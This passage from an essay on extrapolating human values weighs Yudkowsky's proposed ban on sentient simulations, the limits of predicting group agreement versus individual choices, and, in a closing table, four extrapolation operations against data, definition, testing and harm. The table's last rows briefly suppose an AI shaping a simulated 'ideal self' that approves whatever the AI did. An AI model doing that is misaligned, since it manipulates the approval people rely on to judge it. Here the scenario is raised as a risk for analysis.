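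The risk is greatest for shared history. Simulating a year of thought involves one man, while simulating thirty years in the valley also involves his family and neighbours, and perhaps grandchildren who exist only in the simulation. The AI would also have to run the history several times to see whether the result varied. If these people can suffer, each run adds suffering, and it is unclear what the AI would owe them when the run ends.

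Yudkowsky replies that he can imagine people roughly without creating new ones in his head. A ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, but the AI might still be able to predict what humanity as a whole would agree on. For example, an AI using an approximate extrapolation might be 99% confident that a perfect one would show 78% to 82% of people agreeing on something. He thinks such predictions could be enough for "emergency first aid", meaning a few measures people obviously need, and for writing a better successor to the first procedure.

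Averages can be easier to predict than individuals. If 10,000 people each have an 80% chance of agreeing, and their decisions are independent, the share who agree will almost certainly be between 78% and 82%, even though nobody can say which of them will agree. Some of the evidence on language models fits this, since they have predicted the average effects of messages much better than individual reactions.

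But both assumptions are doubtful for shared history. The AI has to estimate the 80% correctly, and simulating more people doesn't remove an error that all the simulations share. Jang's agents would probably be just as far from the real surveys if there were a million of them. And people's decisions aren't independent if they influence each other. A society that could go either way might end up 80% in favour or 80% against, and then the average is no easier to predict than one person's choice.

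Yudkowsky guesses that people are more likely to agree where the need is more obvious. This seems right for curing diseases or preventing wars, but it doesn't help the farmer's daughter, because even a perfect forecast that 80% of fathers would let their daughters go wouldn't show whether hers would.

He also worried that a ban on sentient simulations could bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting. It might also prevent the AI from working out how people would decide certain moral questions, including which simulations count as sentient. The AI would need a rule about which simulations it may run before it could find out what rule people would want. He had no solution and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

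The bias would probably be worst where feelings matter most. A rough model may be good enough to predict what the farmer thinks of a five-year lease, but much worse at predicting how he would grieve if strangers bought the land. If the AI can't model that grief in detail, it may underestimate how much the sale would hurt him.

### The four operations against the four criteria

| Operation | Data about the person | Precise definition | Check against real people | Possible harm |
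|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Good on present opinions, but few people have a record of how they reacted to bad news | Clear for facts that someone can state, unclear for experiences that change the person | Researchers can tell people the facts and ask again, though answers also vary by themselves | Someone could use the model to manipulate the person |
| Thinking faster | Nobody has a record of thoughts the person hasn't had yet | There is no single way to scale up a person's reasoning | Feasible for short reflection, where models barely beat guessing, but not for unlimited thought | Manipulation again, and a detailed simulated thinker might suffer |
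| Becoming more the person one wished to be | People can report some of their ideals, but may hide or misjudge others | It is unclear how far a trait should change, or which ideal should win | Panels can test predictions of natural change, but approval by the changed self proves little | The AI could create a self that approves of whatever the AI did |
| Growing up farther together | The AI needs data on everyone involved, and the agents of Jang and colleagues had only five facts each | It is unclear who should meet whom, and who should listen to whom | Feasible for a few days of discussion, which the agents failed to reproduce, but not for decades | Many simulated people might be able to suffer, over several runs |
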